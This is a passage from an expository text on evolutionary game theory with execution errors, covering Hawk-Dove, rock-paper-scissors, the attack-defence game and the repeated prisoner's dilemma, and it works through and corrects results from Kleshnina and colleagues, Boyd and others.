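This lies strictly between 0 and 1 if λ is below 1/6 or above 2/7. The population then settles at this mix, because increasing h lowers ν(1 − 2y) whether ν is positive or negative.

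When λ is between 1/6 and 2/7, fewer than half of the birds fight, whatever their intentions, so fighting is always the better action. Within this range, ν is negative when λ is below 3/13, so a bird is more likely to fight if it intends Dove than if it intends Hawk, and Dove takes over. Above 3/13, ν is positive and Hawk takes over. At exactly 3/13, every bird fights with probability 6/13 whatever it intends, so selection favors neither strategy.

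| Competence λ | Share that intends Hawk | Share that fights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 23.5% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 48% |
| 3/13 | any | 46.2% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 47.5% |
| 0.3 | 88.9% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

The intended shares come from the paper's formula. The paper doesn't calculate the executed shares, but they follow from y = Qᵀx. Exactly half of the birds fight wherever both intentions coexist, and the share that fights never falls below 6/13 at any level of competence. That share changes by less than four percentage points as intentions shift from all Dove to all Hawk.

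*Mistakes can stabilise the dynamics of rock-paper-scissors games* (Kleshnina, Streipert and colleagues, 2021) also prints this formula without the transpose, but uses the transpose in one of its worked examples.

Errors also leave the birds slightly better off. Their average payoff is 1 − 2y², which is 0.5 whenever half of them fight and about 0.57 when 6/13 do.

The swings in intention would take a very long time. Between λ = 3/13 and 2/7, the equation gives rare Hawks a growth rate of at most 0.01, compared with 1 in a population without errors, although Kleshnina and colleagues say that the share of Hawks starts to grow rapidly just above 3/13. Selection is weak because the two intentions lead to almost the same behaviour. At λ = 0.2, Hawks fight 44 per cent of the time and Doves 48 per cent, and the share of Hawks takes about 2,300 units of time to fall from a half to 1 per cent.

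A population that is still learning is unlikely to stay in this range for that long. Kleshnina and colleagues also study this game with λ rising along an S-shaped curve, λ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(αt − b))), where a sets the steepness, b the delay and α the speed of learning relative to reproduction. λ then takes (ln 2)/(aα) units of time to rise from 1/6 to 2/7. If aα = 1, this is about 0.7 units, which is too short for intentions to change much. They would reach the extremes only if learning were thousands of times slower or stopped while λ was in this range.

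If they do reach the extremes, behaviour changes suddenly when the errors stop. The share that fights would jump from 47.5 to 100 per cent in a population that has settled at λ = 0.25, and drop from 48 per cent to almost nothing in one that has settled at λ = 0.2. Selection eventually restores the even split unless one intention has disappeared. Starting from 0.1 per cent Hawks, an error-free population needs about nine units of time to reach 40 per cent.

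### When the intention reverses

The factor ν plays the same role in every game with two actions. The advantage of intending the first action over the second is ν times the advantage of actually executing it. Kleshnina, Kaveh and Chatterjee (2020), in *The role of behavioural plasticity in finite vs infinite populations*, show that selection reverses its ranking of the two intentions when ν changes sign. If novices who intend the first and second actions execute them with probabilities α and β, this happens at

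λ = (1 − α − β)/(2 − α − β).

A reversal requires α + β < 1, which means that novices who intend the first action must execute it less often than novices who intend the second action do. Ordinary clumsiness doesn't produce this, because ν can't be negative if each type succeeds at least half the time.

In the donation game, a form of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses c and the partner gains b. Defecting always earns a player c more, so intended cooperation spreads whenever ν is negative. The 2020 paper presents this as a way in which errors can promote cooperation, although it also describes the winning cooperators as imitators of defectors. The second description is more accurate, because at any λ selection favours whichever intention leads to less actual cooperation. For example, if the first row of the same S applies to intended cooperators and the second to intended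 defectors, then at λ = 0 the intended cooperators cooperate 30 per cent of the time and the intended defectors 60 per cent. As the intended cooperators take over, actual cooperation falls to 30 per cent.

The paper's snowdrift game gives a cooperator 2 against another cooperator and 1 against a defector, while a defector gets 3 and 0. These payoffs lead to exactly the same equation as the Hawk-Dove game, with cooperation in the place of Hawk, and therefore to the same thresholds. (The paper's text has cooperators winning between 1/6 and 3/13, but its payoff formula makes defectors the winners there.)

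Errors also affect the chances of a single newcomer in a finite population. If selection had no effect, a newcomer's descendants would take over a population of N with probability 1/N. In a large population under weak selection, a newcomer in a coordination game has a better chance than this if the dividing line x* between the two basins is below one third. Suppose newcomers execute their action with probability γ and residents execute theirs with probability η. Provided ν = γ + η − 1 is positive, the condition becomes

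x* < [γ + 2(1 − η)]/3.

The right-hand side is the frequency of the newcomers' action when a third of the population intends to play it. Kleshnina and colleagues give a different expression, which seems to contain an algebraic error, but the one used here agrees with their worked example. In that example, x* is 2/3, and newcomers who never err have the advantage only if residents err more than half the time.

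### Why behaviour stays the same

The constant 50 per cent of fights in the Hawk-Dove example has a general explanation. If an error-free game has a mixed equilibrium ŷ that includes every action, then all actions earn the same amount c against ŷ. In matrix form, Rŷ = cu, where u is a column of ones.

Now let players make errors, and assume that Q has an inverse. If they shift their intentions to x = (Qᵀ)⁻¹ŷ, the executed mix is still ŷ. The payoffs to intentions are then

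QRQᵀx = QRŷ = cQu = cu.

The last step holds because each row of Q adds up to 1. All intentions earn the same payoff, so x is an equilibrium of the game with errors, provided none of its entries is negative.

The argument also works in reverse. At any equilibrium with errors that includes every intention, QRy = cu for some c. Multiplying by the inverse of Q gives Ry = cu, so all actions earn the same against the executed mix y. If ŷ is the only mix with this property, then y = ŷ.

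Graham, Kleshnina and Filar (2022) prove a version of this result for two separate players in *Where Do Mistakes Lead?*. The papers on populations don't state it in this general form, but the proof needs only the steps above. A player at a mixed equilibrium has no reason to prefer one action to another, so a slip doesn't lower the player's payoff as long as the opponents' overall behaviour stays the same. It stays the same because the opponents' intended play shifts to cancel their errors.

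If ŷ is an ESS, so is x. For a mix that includes every action, the ESS condition reduces to zᵀRz < 0 for every nonzero change z whose entries add up to zero. With errors, a change z in intentions becomes a change Qᵀz in behaviour. Qᵀz is also nonzero and its entries also add up to zero, so the inequality still holds.

Mistakes can destabilize a mix that is stable without being an ESS, such as the one in the ring of three types from the first section. If the first type executes the third type's action 44 per cent of the time, and the second type does so 60 per cent of the time, the same executed mix is still an equilibrium, but the population moves away from it.

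Cancellation has a limit because the share of players with a given intention can't fall below zero. In the Hawk-Dove game, the share of intended Hawks required to keep fights at 50 per cent falls as λ rises, reaching zero at λ = 1/6. Above 1/6, intentions can't adjust any further, so behaviour has to change.

The result also allows errors to have a large effect on where a population ends up. In the stag hunt, the mixed equilibrium separates two basins of attraction. This boundary, measured in executed actions, doesn't move when errors begin. But errors can suddenly lower the share of hunters who actually pursue the stag, which is how the population in the first section crossed the boundary.

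### Shared errors and errors that depend on the intention

Suppose all rows of S are the same list s, so that novices behave identically whatever they intend. A player who intends action i then earns λ(Ry)ᵢ + (1 − λ)sᵀRy. The second term doesn't depend on i and drops out when selection compares intentions. What remains is

ẋᵢ = λxᵢ[(Ry)ᵢ − xᵀRy], where y = λx + (1 − λ)s.

A player's own errors appear only as the factor λ in front, which slows selection but can't change which intention does best. Opponents' errors can change the outcome because they change y, the behaviour that everyone faces.

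In the stag hunt, for instance, a hunter who errs 10 per cent of the time should still intend whichever action is better against what the others actually do. Hunting stag becomes less attractive because the other hunters err. This argument assumes that selection rewards the intended action for the result of whatever the player actually does. Some learning algorithms reward the executed action instead.

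For the special case in which novices choose all n actions equally often, Kleshnina and colleagues show that the game with errors is equivalent to the original game with a bonus for each intention. The bonus for intention i is (1 − λ)/(λn) times the sum of row i of R. A strategy with a high row sum does well against a random opponent, and it gains when opponents become more random. An equilibrium that includes every action moves from x̂ to

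x = (x̂ − (1 − λ)/n)/λ,

where the subtraction applies to every entry. If x̂ gives an action less than an even share, players intend it less often as errors increase, until nobody intends it at all.

If all rows of the payoff matrix have the same sum, random errors do not change the equilibrium mix of intended strategies. The Hawk-Dove game above meets this condition because both rows add up to 1. With λ = 0.8, the population still settles at half Hawks and half Doves, but it moves at 64 per cent of the error-free speed, because a player's own errors and the opponents' errors each contribute a factor of 0.8.

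Shared errors can also be biased. Suppose every mistake leads to Dove, as it might if tired birds give up. The share that fights is then λh, and the population settles at h = 1/(2λ), where that share is 50 per cent. This puts the share intending Hawk at 62.5 per cent when λ = 0.8. At λ = 0.5 every bird intends Hawk, and if competence falls further, fights become rarer.

When the rows differ, a player's own errors can also change the ranking of intentions. Suppose that, against an opponent whose behaviour is fixed, a tennis player's ambitious shot earns 2 on average if she executes it, her safe shot earns 1.8, and a ball in the net earns nothing. If both shots go into the net 20 per cent of the time, the ambitious shot is better, by 1.6 to 1.44. If the safe shot goes into the net only 5 per cent of the time, it earns 1.71 and becomes the better choice.

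Errors are shared in this sense only if each action is equally likely to happen by mistake whichever other action the player intended. Equal error rates don't guarantee this. If two tennis shots both go wrong 20 per cent of the time, but one usually fails by landing in the net and the other by becoming a weak return, the errors can still change how the shots rank.

Games with only two actions are simpler, because any Q with ν of at least zero is equivalent to one with shared errors. For example, if Hawks slip half the time and Doves never do, the population behaves as if every bird had a 50 per cent chance of being made to play Dove, whatever it intended. Differences between the rows can therefore change the ranking in these games only if ν is negative, as it is in the Hawk-Dove example where the ranking reverses between 1/6 and 3/13.

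### Attack and defence

Graham and colleagues illustrate cancellation with a game between two pilots. The attacker chooses one of three sites to bomb, and the defender chooses one to protect. If they choose different sites, the attacker gains 3, 4 or 5, depending on which site he destroys, and the defender loses the same amount. If they choose the same site, neither gains anything.

Without errors, the attacker's best strategy is to choose the three sites with probabilities 20/47, 15/47 and 12/47. He goes to the most valuable site least often because the defender is most likely to be there. The defender's best probabilities are 7/47, 17/47 and 23/47. The attacker then gains 120/47, or about 2.55, on average, which is called the value of the game.

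Both pilots sometimes get lost. The attacker reaches his intended site with probability λ and otherwise ends up at one of the three sites at random. The same is true of the defender, with competence μ in place of λ.

The attacker can still achieve his ideal mix as long as random arrivals alone don't take him to any site more often than that mix calls for. The critical site is the third, which he wants to attack only 12/47 of the time. Random arrivals take him there with probability (1 − λ)/3, so he needs (1 − λ)/3 ≤ 12/47, or λ ≥ 11/47. For the defender, the critical site is the first, which he wants to protect only 7/47 of the time, so the same calculation gives μ ≥ 26/47. If λ and μ both meet these thresholds, about 0.23 and 0.55, the value of the game is the same as if neither pilot ever got lost.

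At λ = 0.5, for instance, the attacker should aim for the three sites with probabilities of about 52, 30 and 18 per cent, so that his actual attacks, including random arrivals, match the ideal mix.

A defender with μ = 0.5 arrives at the first site one time in six even if he never intends to protect it, which is slightly more often than he would like. When both pilots have a competence of 0.5, the value of the game rises to about 2.58 in the attacker's favour. If both always arrive at random, it is 8/3, or about 2.67.

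The differences are larger when only one pilot gets lost. A completely lost attacker visits each site a third of the time, so a perfect defender always protects the third site and limits the attacker's average gain to 7/3. A completely lost defender leaves the third site open two thirds of the time, so a perfect attacker always goes there and gains 10/3 on average.

The plateau affects how much training is worthwhile. Graham and colleagues let the pilots play repeatedly and raise their competence in steps of one fifth. Each step subtracts 0.1 from a pilot's payoff, and each round is worth 99 per cent as much as the one before. In equilibrium, attackers who start with no skill stop training at a competence of 0.4 and defenders at 0.6, in each case the first step past their threshold. More training would make their flights more accurate, but it wouldn't change how often each site is attacked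 or defended.

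## Where mistakes overturn the outcome: ties, cycles and unequal skill

Small errors leave a strategy stable if every alternative does strictly worse. Two kinds of game do not meet this condition. In the first, strategies tie, and errors of any size can break the tie. In the second, no strategy is stable without errors, but frequent errors can create a stable one.

### A tie that any error breaks

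The Hawk-Dove-Retaliator game from the first section contains a tie.

| Payoff to | against Hawk | against Dove | against Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retaliator | −1 | 1 | 1 |

When there are no Hawks, Doves and Retaliators both earn 1 and can coexist in any proportion. Kleshnina and colleagues added errors to this game in their 2018 paper on incompetence. In their error pattern S, novices who intend to play Hawk act as Hawk or Dove with equal probability. Those who intend to play Dove choose among the three actions at random, and those who intend to play Retaliator act as Hawk, Dove and Retaliator with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

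Suppose nearly all the birds intend to play Retaliator and λ = 1 − ε, where ε is small and positive. A bird's opponents then attack by accident in ε/4 of its encounters. A Retaliator fights back and gets −1, while a Dove gives way and gets 0, so retaliating lowers a bird's average payoff by ε/4. But Doves attack by accident in ε/3 of their encounters, which is ε/12 more often than Retaliators do, and each attack on a Retaliator gets them −1 instead of 1. This lowers their average payoff by ε/6, so Doves still do better than Retaliators by ε/12.

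The exact advantage of intending Dove over intending Retaliator is (1 − λ)(3λ − 1)/24 when nearly everyone intends Retaliator, and (1 − λ)(6λ − 1)/12 when nearly everyone intends Dove. Both are positive for every λ between 1/3 and 1, so Doves displace Retaliators in that range. When errors are rare, Hawks can invade once Doves exceed about two thirds of the population. The population then settles at a mix of Hawks and Doves, where a share of 3λ/(5λ + 1), or about half, intends Hawk. The average payoff falls from about 1 to about 0.5.

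Rarer errors slow this process but don't reverse it. At λ = 0.99, Doves take about 4,100 time units to grow from 1 per cent of the flock to two thirds.

A dynamical system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of movement the same. The error-free game is not structurally stable because it has a line of equilibria, one for each proportion of Doves to Retaliators. Nothing pushes the population along that line, so even a tiny added force determines where it goes.

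Which strategy benefits from mistakes depends on the error pattern. If novices who intend Dove attacked half the time instead of a third, their accidental attacks would lower payoffs more than retaliation does, and Retaliators would be ahead by ε/4. A population of Retaliators would then withstand both Doves and Hawks. Two error patterns can therefore lead to opposite outcomes, however rare the errors are.

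Kleshnina and colleagues note that structural stability is uncommon in systems with many strategies, so small errors may matter in nature. Exact ties would be rare if payoffs were arbitrary numbers, but this one arises because Retaliators never use their plan to fight back when there are no Hawks. The tie behind the responder's threat in the ultimatum game also comes from an unused plan.

### How errors stop a cycle

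In rock-paper-scissors, each action beats one of the others and loses to the third. Biologists have used the game to describe competition between mating strategies in side-blotched lizards and between strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. Kleshnina and colleagues studied versions in which a loss costs more than a win gains, including one in which the losses are unequal.

| Payoff to | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
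|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Scissors | −3 | 1 | 0 |

Without errors, this game has an unstable mixed equilibrium with 10/32 Rock, 13/32 Paper and 9/32 Scissors. A population that starts near it spirals outwards until it is almost all Rock, then almost all Paper, then almost all Scissors, and so on.

Suppose novices choose all three actions equally often, whatever they intend. As the last section explained, these errors have the same effect as giving each intention a bonus of k times the sum of its row, where k = (1 − λ)/(3λ). The row sums are −1 for Rock and −2 for the other two, so errors give Rock a gain of k over the others. In an all-Rock population without errors, Paper earns 1 more than Rock. With errors, Paper's advantage is 1 − k, which is negative when k exceeds 1, or equivalently when λ is below 1/4. Scissors does badly against Rock at any λ,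 so all-Rock is stable below this threshold. At λ = 1/4, players fail to carry out their intended action half the time.

The mixed equilibrium survives to a slightly lower λ. Its shares are the error-free shares minus (1 − λ)/3, all divided by λ. Scissors has the smallest share, which reaches zero when (1 − λ)/3 = 9/32, or λ = 5/32. The formula therefore holds for λ near 1, not near 0 as is sometimes printed. At λ = 0.1 it would give Scissors a share of minus 19 per cent.

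Errors never make this mixed equilibrium stable. An ESS that includes every action requires zᵀRz to be negative (see the previous section). In this game it is always positive, with or without errors, so the population moves away from the mix. The cycle stops only because the population gets stuck at all-Rock.

In the ordinary game, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a population without errors circles the equal mix forever. With execution errors it still circles, as long as a mixed equilibrium exists, because the payoffs to intentions still add up to zero in every encounter. But mutation, even as a tiny steady inflow of all three types, makes the population spiral inwards and settle at the equal mix.

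Kleshnina and colleagues also studied a balanced version in which every win scores 1 and every loss scores −2. Errors that are the same for everyone can't favour any strategy because the payoff matrix's row sums are equal, so the researchers used unequal ones. Novices who intend Rock play Rock with probability 1/3 and Paper with probability 2/3. Those who intend Paper play Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and those who intend Scissors play all three equally often.

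| Competence λ | Stable if everyone intends it |
|---|---|
| Above 0.4 | None |
| 0.287 to 0.4 | Scissors |
| 0.209 to 0.287 | Scissors or Paper |
| 0.2 to 0.209 | Any of the three |
| 1/13 to 0.2 | Scissors or Rock |
| Below 1/13 | Rock |

Scissors becomes stable first because players who intend Rock, which beats Scissors, often play Paper by mistake, and Paper loses to Scissors. Where the table lists more than one strategy, which one takes over depends on the starting mix.

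Behaviour remains varied even after everyone has come to intend the same action. In the lopsided game at λ = 0.2, an all-Rock population plays Rock 47 per cent of the time and Paper and Scissors 27 per cent each. In the balanced game at λ = 0, a population that always intends Rock plays Paper in two encounters out of three and never plays Scissors. An observer might conclude that several types coexist when only one is left.

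Kleshnina and colleagues suggest that such errors could help explain why biologists rarely see these cycles in wild communities. In their two examples, however, every type has to fail at least 40 or 50 per cent of the time before the cycle stops. A simpler explanation is that the error-free cycle takes each type close to extinction in turn, so in a finite population one of them will eventually die out by chance. If Scissors disappears, for instance, Paper beats Rock and the cycle ends without any mistakes.

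### A more skilful mutant

All these results assume that all players, including newcomers, are equally competent. Suppose instead that a newcomer who never makes mistakes enters the all-Rock population at λ = 0.2. Its opponents play Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities 7/15, 4/15 and 4/15.

| Newcomer's intention | Payoff if as clumsy as the residents | Payoff if error-free |
|---|---|---|
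| Rock | −0.52 | −0.27 |
| Paper | −0.53 | −0.33 |
| Scissors | −0.69 | −1.13 |

The clumsy Rock residents earn −0.52. Clumsy Paper players would earn only slightly less, but that is enough to keep them out. An error-free Rock player, however, earns about 0.25 more than the residents and can invade, as can an error-free Paper player. All-Rock is therefore stable only against equally clumsy rivals.

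In this population, every extra 0.1 of competence raises a Rock player's payoff by about 0.03, so selection favours mutants with even small improvements unless acquiring the extra competence lowers their payoff by more than that. Once the whole population has improved beyond λ = 1/4, equally competent Paper players can invade and the cycle starts again.

If error-free Rock players take over first, the outcome depends on how skilful the next newcomers are. Paper players with a competence of 0.2 earn −1/3 against these Rock players, who earn 0 against each other. Paper can invade only if its competence exceeds 0.4. Rock may therefore persist as long as its rivals are unskilled, but this time because of its own skill.

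No error-free mutant can earn more than the residents of an error-prone population if the mix of actions the residents actually play, y, is a Nash equilibrium of the error-free game. If y isn't a Nash equilibrium, some mutant can earn more by choosing the action that does best against y. Each of the two rock-paper-scissors games has only one Nash equilibrium, the unstable mix. None of the stable populations in which everyone intends the same action plays that mix, so an error-free mutant can earn more than the residents in all of them.

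The Hawk-Dove game of the last section includes both cases. Where both intentions coexist, half the birds fight, which is a Nash equilibrium, so a more accurate bird earns no more than the others. At λ = 0.2, where every bird intends Dove and 48 per cent fight, an error-free Hawk earns 0.56 and the residents earn 0.54. Selection would favour greater accuracy only in the second case, provided the extra skill reduces a bird's payoff by less than 0.02.

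### Competence that rises and falls

Competence may also change for the whole population at once. In their 2018 paper on nonlinear learning, Kleshnina and colleagues calculate how long a learning population remains in what they call its weak phase, before λ passes the last critical value λᵘ. With the S-shaped learning curve from the last section, this takes

tᵘ = [b − (1/a) ln((1 − λᵘ)/λᵘ)]/α.

In the Hawk-Dove example, λᵘ is 2/7. If a = 1 and b = 5, the phase lasts about 4 units of time when learning is as fast as reproduction (α = 1) and about 41 when learning is ten times slower.

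They also varied λ between 0 and 1 as a sine wave to represent seasons. When they applied this to Hawks, Doves and Retaliators, an error pattern that mixed all three behaviours produced a recurring cycle in the population. Another pattern, in which only Hawks and Doves swapped behaviour, had no effect.

The outcome also depends on how quickly competence varies. In the lopsided rock-paper-scissors game, λ is below 1/4 for a third of each cycle. If the cycle is long, intended Rock can take over almost completely during that time and then give way to Paper as competence returns. If the cycle is very short compared with the pace of selection, the population responds to an average of λ that gives more weight to times when players are competent, because selection is stronger then. With errors that are the same for everyone, this average is the mean of λ² divided by the mean of λ, which is 3/4,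 whereas the plain mean of λ is 1/2. A population that is completely incompetent for part of each cycle can therefore evolve as if it made fairly few mistakes.

Kleshnina, McKerral and colleagues likewise find that environmental shifts can break an existing cycle between types or create a new one (*Shifts in evolutionary balance of phenotypes under environmental changes*, 2022).

### Which strategy to relearn first

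Players may also recover some skills sooner than others. In *Prioritised Learning in Snowdrift-Type Games*, Kleshnina, Streipert and colleagues (2020) consider a population that needs two strategies, such as Hawk and Dove, and has become worse at both after its environment changed. The population has a separate competence level for each strategy and can improve only one at a time. They assume that the mix of intentions settles quickly after each improvement, and look for the order of learning that keeps a measure of fitness as high as possible throughout.

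For the Hawk-Dove game, this measure is 2(g − ½)(d − ½), where g is the probability that a bird intending to play Hawk does so, and d is the same probability for Dove. If g is 0.9 and d is 0.6, the measure starts at 0.08. Perfecting Hawk first raises it only to 0.1, while perfecting Dove first raises it to 0.4. Once both are perfect, the measure is 0.5 regardless of the order.

In general, the population should first improve its execution of the strategy with the lower strategic advantage. A strategy's advantage is the difference between its success rate and its share of play at the error-free equilibrium, divided by its error rate. In the example, Hawk has (0.9 − 0.5)/0.1 = 4 and Dove has (0.6 − 0.5)/0.4 = 0.25. If the two advantages differ by 1 or more, the population should master the strategy with the lower one completely before improving the other. If they differ by less, it should improve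 that strategy alone at first, then improve the two in alternating steps.

This often means starting with the strategy that errors have disrupted most, but the payoffs also matter. In an example from Kleshnina and colleagues, players carry out one strategy 90 per cent of the time and the other only 10 per cent, yet the order makes no difference because the error-free equilibrium uses the two strategies in exactly those proportions.

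They describe their measure as the population's mean fitness, but they calculate it after subtracting a number from each column of the payoff matrix to make the diagonal zero. This standard simplification doesn't affect how the population evolves, but it changes the average payoff by an amount that depends on competence. The actual average stays constant during relearning because errors cancel out as long as both intentions coexist. In the Hawk-Dove game, the birds earn an average of 0.5 at every step.

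The measure also equals the rate at which a small disturbance to the mix of intentions dies away, so the recommended order is best understood as the one that restores the population's resilience soonest. In the example, perfecting Dove first makes the population recover five times as fast as before, while perfecting Hawk first makes it recover only 25 per cent faster.

The model doesn't imply that natural selection would follow this order, because a more accurate bird earns no more than the others. A trainer who controlled the whole population could still choose this order.

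### Finite populations

The replicator equation describes an infinite population, in which even a tiny advantage eventually prevails. Kleshnina and colleagues also used the Moran process, a standard model of finite populations. At each step, one individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces another individual chosen at random. Sooner or later, everyone descends from a single individual.

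In large populations, the replicator equation and the Moran process agree on which of two intentions has the advantage, but in small populations the advantage may hardly matter. In the Hawk-Dove game at λ = 0.2, the replicator equation predicts that Doves replace Hawks completely. But in a population of 100 Hawks with fitness equal to 1 plus the payoff, a single newcomer that intends Dove takes over with a probability of about 1.1 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a newcomer with no advantage. Among 10,000 Hawks, its probability is about 0.3 per cent, thirty times that of a newcomer with no advantage. These reversals therefore have little effect unless the population is both large and slow to learn.

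In games with two stable strategies, such as the stag hunt, mistakes can also affect which type replaces the other more easily. Under weak selection in a large population, stag hunters replace hare hunters more easily than the reverse if, when half the population intends to hunt stag, the share that actually does so exceeds the dividing line x*. If both types err equally often, that share is always one half, so errors can't change the result, but unequal error rates can. If a hare is worth 0.8, x* is also 0.8, and stag hunters who never err replace hare hunters more easily only if hare hunters mistakenly go after the stag more than 60 per cent of the time.

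Kleshnina and colleagues suggest that mistakes could also help cooperators enter a population of defectors. The newcomers would at first defect by mistake, which would protect them from exploitation, and would learn to cooperate once they had taken over. In the donation game, this is possible but unlikely. If the defectors never err, newcomers can at best match their payoff, by always defecting, so a newcomer takes over no more often than it would by chance. After the newcomers learn to cooperate, a single new defector would again have the advantage.

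### No test in a living population

None of these papers tests its predictions on real organisms. In 2018, Kleshnina and colleagues called for laboratory experiments and suggested using bacteria. They especially wanted to know whether a behaviour that selection has eliminated as a strategy could persist as a mistake and become common again when conditions change.

A version of the model for marine bacteria is also purely theoretical. Some cells drift with the water, while others spend energy swimming towards nutrients. Errors go in only one direction, because cells built for swimming may fail to swim, but drifting cells lack the equipment to swim by mistake. If 20 per cent of cells swim at the error-free equilibrium, and swimmers fail half the time, 40 per cent of the population must be of the swimming type to produce the same behaviour.

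Bacteria could also help researchers distinguish intended strategies from executed play, which is normally all an observer sees. If genes determine a cell's intended strategy, researchers could count the types by sequencing and measure behaviour separately under a microscope. They could then estimate Q from cells of a known type and check whether the mix of types changes at the predicted error rates. To test the assumption of equal skill, they would need to add a strain with the same strategy but fewer mistakes.

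## Repeated games: proofs and computer simulations

When two players meet just once, a mistake affects only that encounter's payoffs. If they meet again, one can respond to the other's mistake, and that response can provoke a further response. As in the ultimatum game, mistakes also lead players into situations that error-free play never reaches, so even very rare mistakes can change which strategies survive.

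Most of this research uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the classic payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. After each round the game continues with probability w, so it lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average.

The best-known strategy for this game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, reports that tit-for-tat won two early computer tournaments, first against 14 other strategies and then in a field of 62. Its weakness is that it cannot correct mistakes.

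### The course of one mistake

Suppose players A and B have been cooperating and B defects by mistake. The table shows their moves if neither makes another mistake, with A's move first, C for cooperation and D for defection.

| Round | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mistake) | C, D | C, D | C, D |
| 2 | D, C | D, C unless A forgives | D, D |
| 3 | C, D | C, D unless B forgives | C, C |
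| 4 | D, C | D, C unless A forgives | C, C |

After one player defects by mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other until someone makes another mistake. That mistake restores cooperation if the player who was about to defect cooperates instead, but it leads to mutual defection if the player who was about to cooperate defects. In a very long game, each of the four possible outcomes occurs in a quarter of the rounds. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) calculate in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* that the average payoff is then (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

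This average is the same whether players slip once in ten moves or once in a million, because rarer slips lengthen the good and bad spells equally. With an error rate of 1 per cent, half of all moves are defections, nearly all of them intentional. Players suffer the full loss only if the game is much longer than the usual time between slips. In a game of ten rounds with an error rate of one in a thousand, 98 per cent of pairs never slip. If errors stop in the middle of a long game, the pair stays in whatever pattern the last slip produced.

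Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the opponent cooperates and sometimes cooperates after a defection (one time in three in the classic version). The feud in the table therefore has a one-in-three chance of ending in each round and lasts an average of two rounds beyond the mistake.

Win-stay lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after 1 or 0. After the mistake, A has received 0 and switches to defection, while B has received 5 and keeps defecting. Both then receive 1 and switch to cooperation, so the pair recovers after two rounds. A win-stay lose-shift pair loses 5 points in total from a mistake, 4 of them in the round of mutual defection, relative to the 6 points a cooperating pair earns each round. A generous tit-for-tat pair loses 3 on average. At an error rate of 1 per cent, players average about 2.95 points per round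 with win-stay lose-shift and 2.97 with generous tit-for-tat.

More forgiveness would end feuds sooner but also invite exploitation. Suppose a player in a very long game defects once against an opponent who forgives with probability f, then cooperates again. The player gains 2 points by defecting, then loses 3 if the opponent retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − f. Defecting once therefore lowers the player's expected score if 3(1 − f) > 2, or f < 1/3. A player who always defects averages 5f + (1 − f) points per round, which is less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation if f < 1/2. The first limit is stricter, and it gives the classic level of 1/3. In the donation game, where a cooperator gives up c to give the partner b, both limits are 1 − c/b.

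### Why no pure strategy is stable without mistakes

A pure strategy prescribes a definite move after every history of the game. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argue that none of these strategies is evolutionarily stable. Brembs explains their reasoning with tit-for-two-tats, a more tolerant version of tit-for-tat that retaliates only after two defections in a row.

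If nobody makes mistakes, tit-for-tat players never defect against each other, so a tit-for-two-tats player among them also always cooperates and earns the same payoff. Because of this tie, tit-for-tat is not an ESS. It can still be neutrally stable, so tit-for-two-tats players wouldn't spread on their own.

But suppose mutation keeps supplying a few suspicious players, who defect in the first round and copy their opponent from then on. Tit-for-tat and a suspicious player take turns defecting, while tit-for-two-tats overlooks the first defection and both sides cooperate from the second round. With w = 0.9, so that games last ten rounds on average, tit-for-tat earns about 23.7 points against a suspicious player and tit-for-two-tats earns 27. Both earn 30 against everyone else, so tit-for-two-tats spreads.

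Other rare players would have the opposite effect. Against a player who defects in every odd-numbered round, tit-for-two-tats never retaliates and earns only 14.2, while tit-for-tat again earns 23.7. How well the two strategies do therefore depends on which rare players are present.

The same reasoning applies to any pure strategy, including always defecting. When a pure strategy plays against itself, it follows a single path and never reaches most histories. A second strategy can make the same moves along that path and different ones elsewhere, so the two earn the same payoffs when only they are present. A rare third strategy can then lead both off the path, to a point where the second does better than the first. This works if the probability of another round, w, is high enough, which with the classic payoffs means above 1/3.

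### How mistakes restore stability

This argument depends on a tie between the newcomer and the residents, which mistakes can break. If every move can go wrong, every finite history has some chance of occurring, even when two residents play each other. A newcomer that responds differently from residents after an unusual history will therefore sometimes do so when playing them. If the residents' response is better, the newcomer earns strictly less than they do, and a sufficiently rare visitor cannot make up the difference.

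*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) shows that when players make mistakes, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Constant defection and a modified version of tit-for-tat both meet this condition. The reasoning is similar to that behind Selten's limit ESS, in which small trembles also break ties.

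Ordinary tit-for-tat is never an ESS, with or without mistakes. After an opponent's slip, retaliating earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, while forgiving earns 3 in every round, so forgiving is better if w exceeds 2/3. If w is below 2/3, a player can do better by defecting in the first round, because that starts the same sequence.

Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, is one modification that works. Each player has a good or bad standing. A player who defects without provocation loses good standing and regains it by cooperating, but a player who retaliates against someone in bad standing keeps it. Contrite players cooperate unless they are in good standing and their opponent is not. If player B defects by mistake, player A retaliates once while B cooperates, and both cooperate again in the next round. The mistake lowers the pair's combined score by 2 points.

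Contrition works only if both players agree about what happened. If A wrongly believes that B defected, A retaliates and considers it justified, while B sees an unprovoked defection. They then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 per round. Win-stay lose-shift recovers from both misperceptions and slips, which is an advantage when players cannot see each other's moves clearly.

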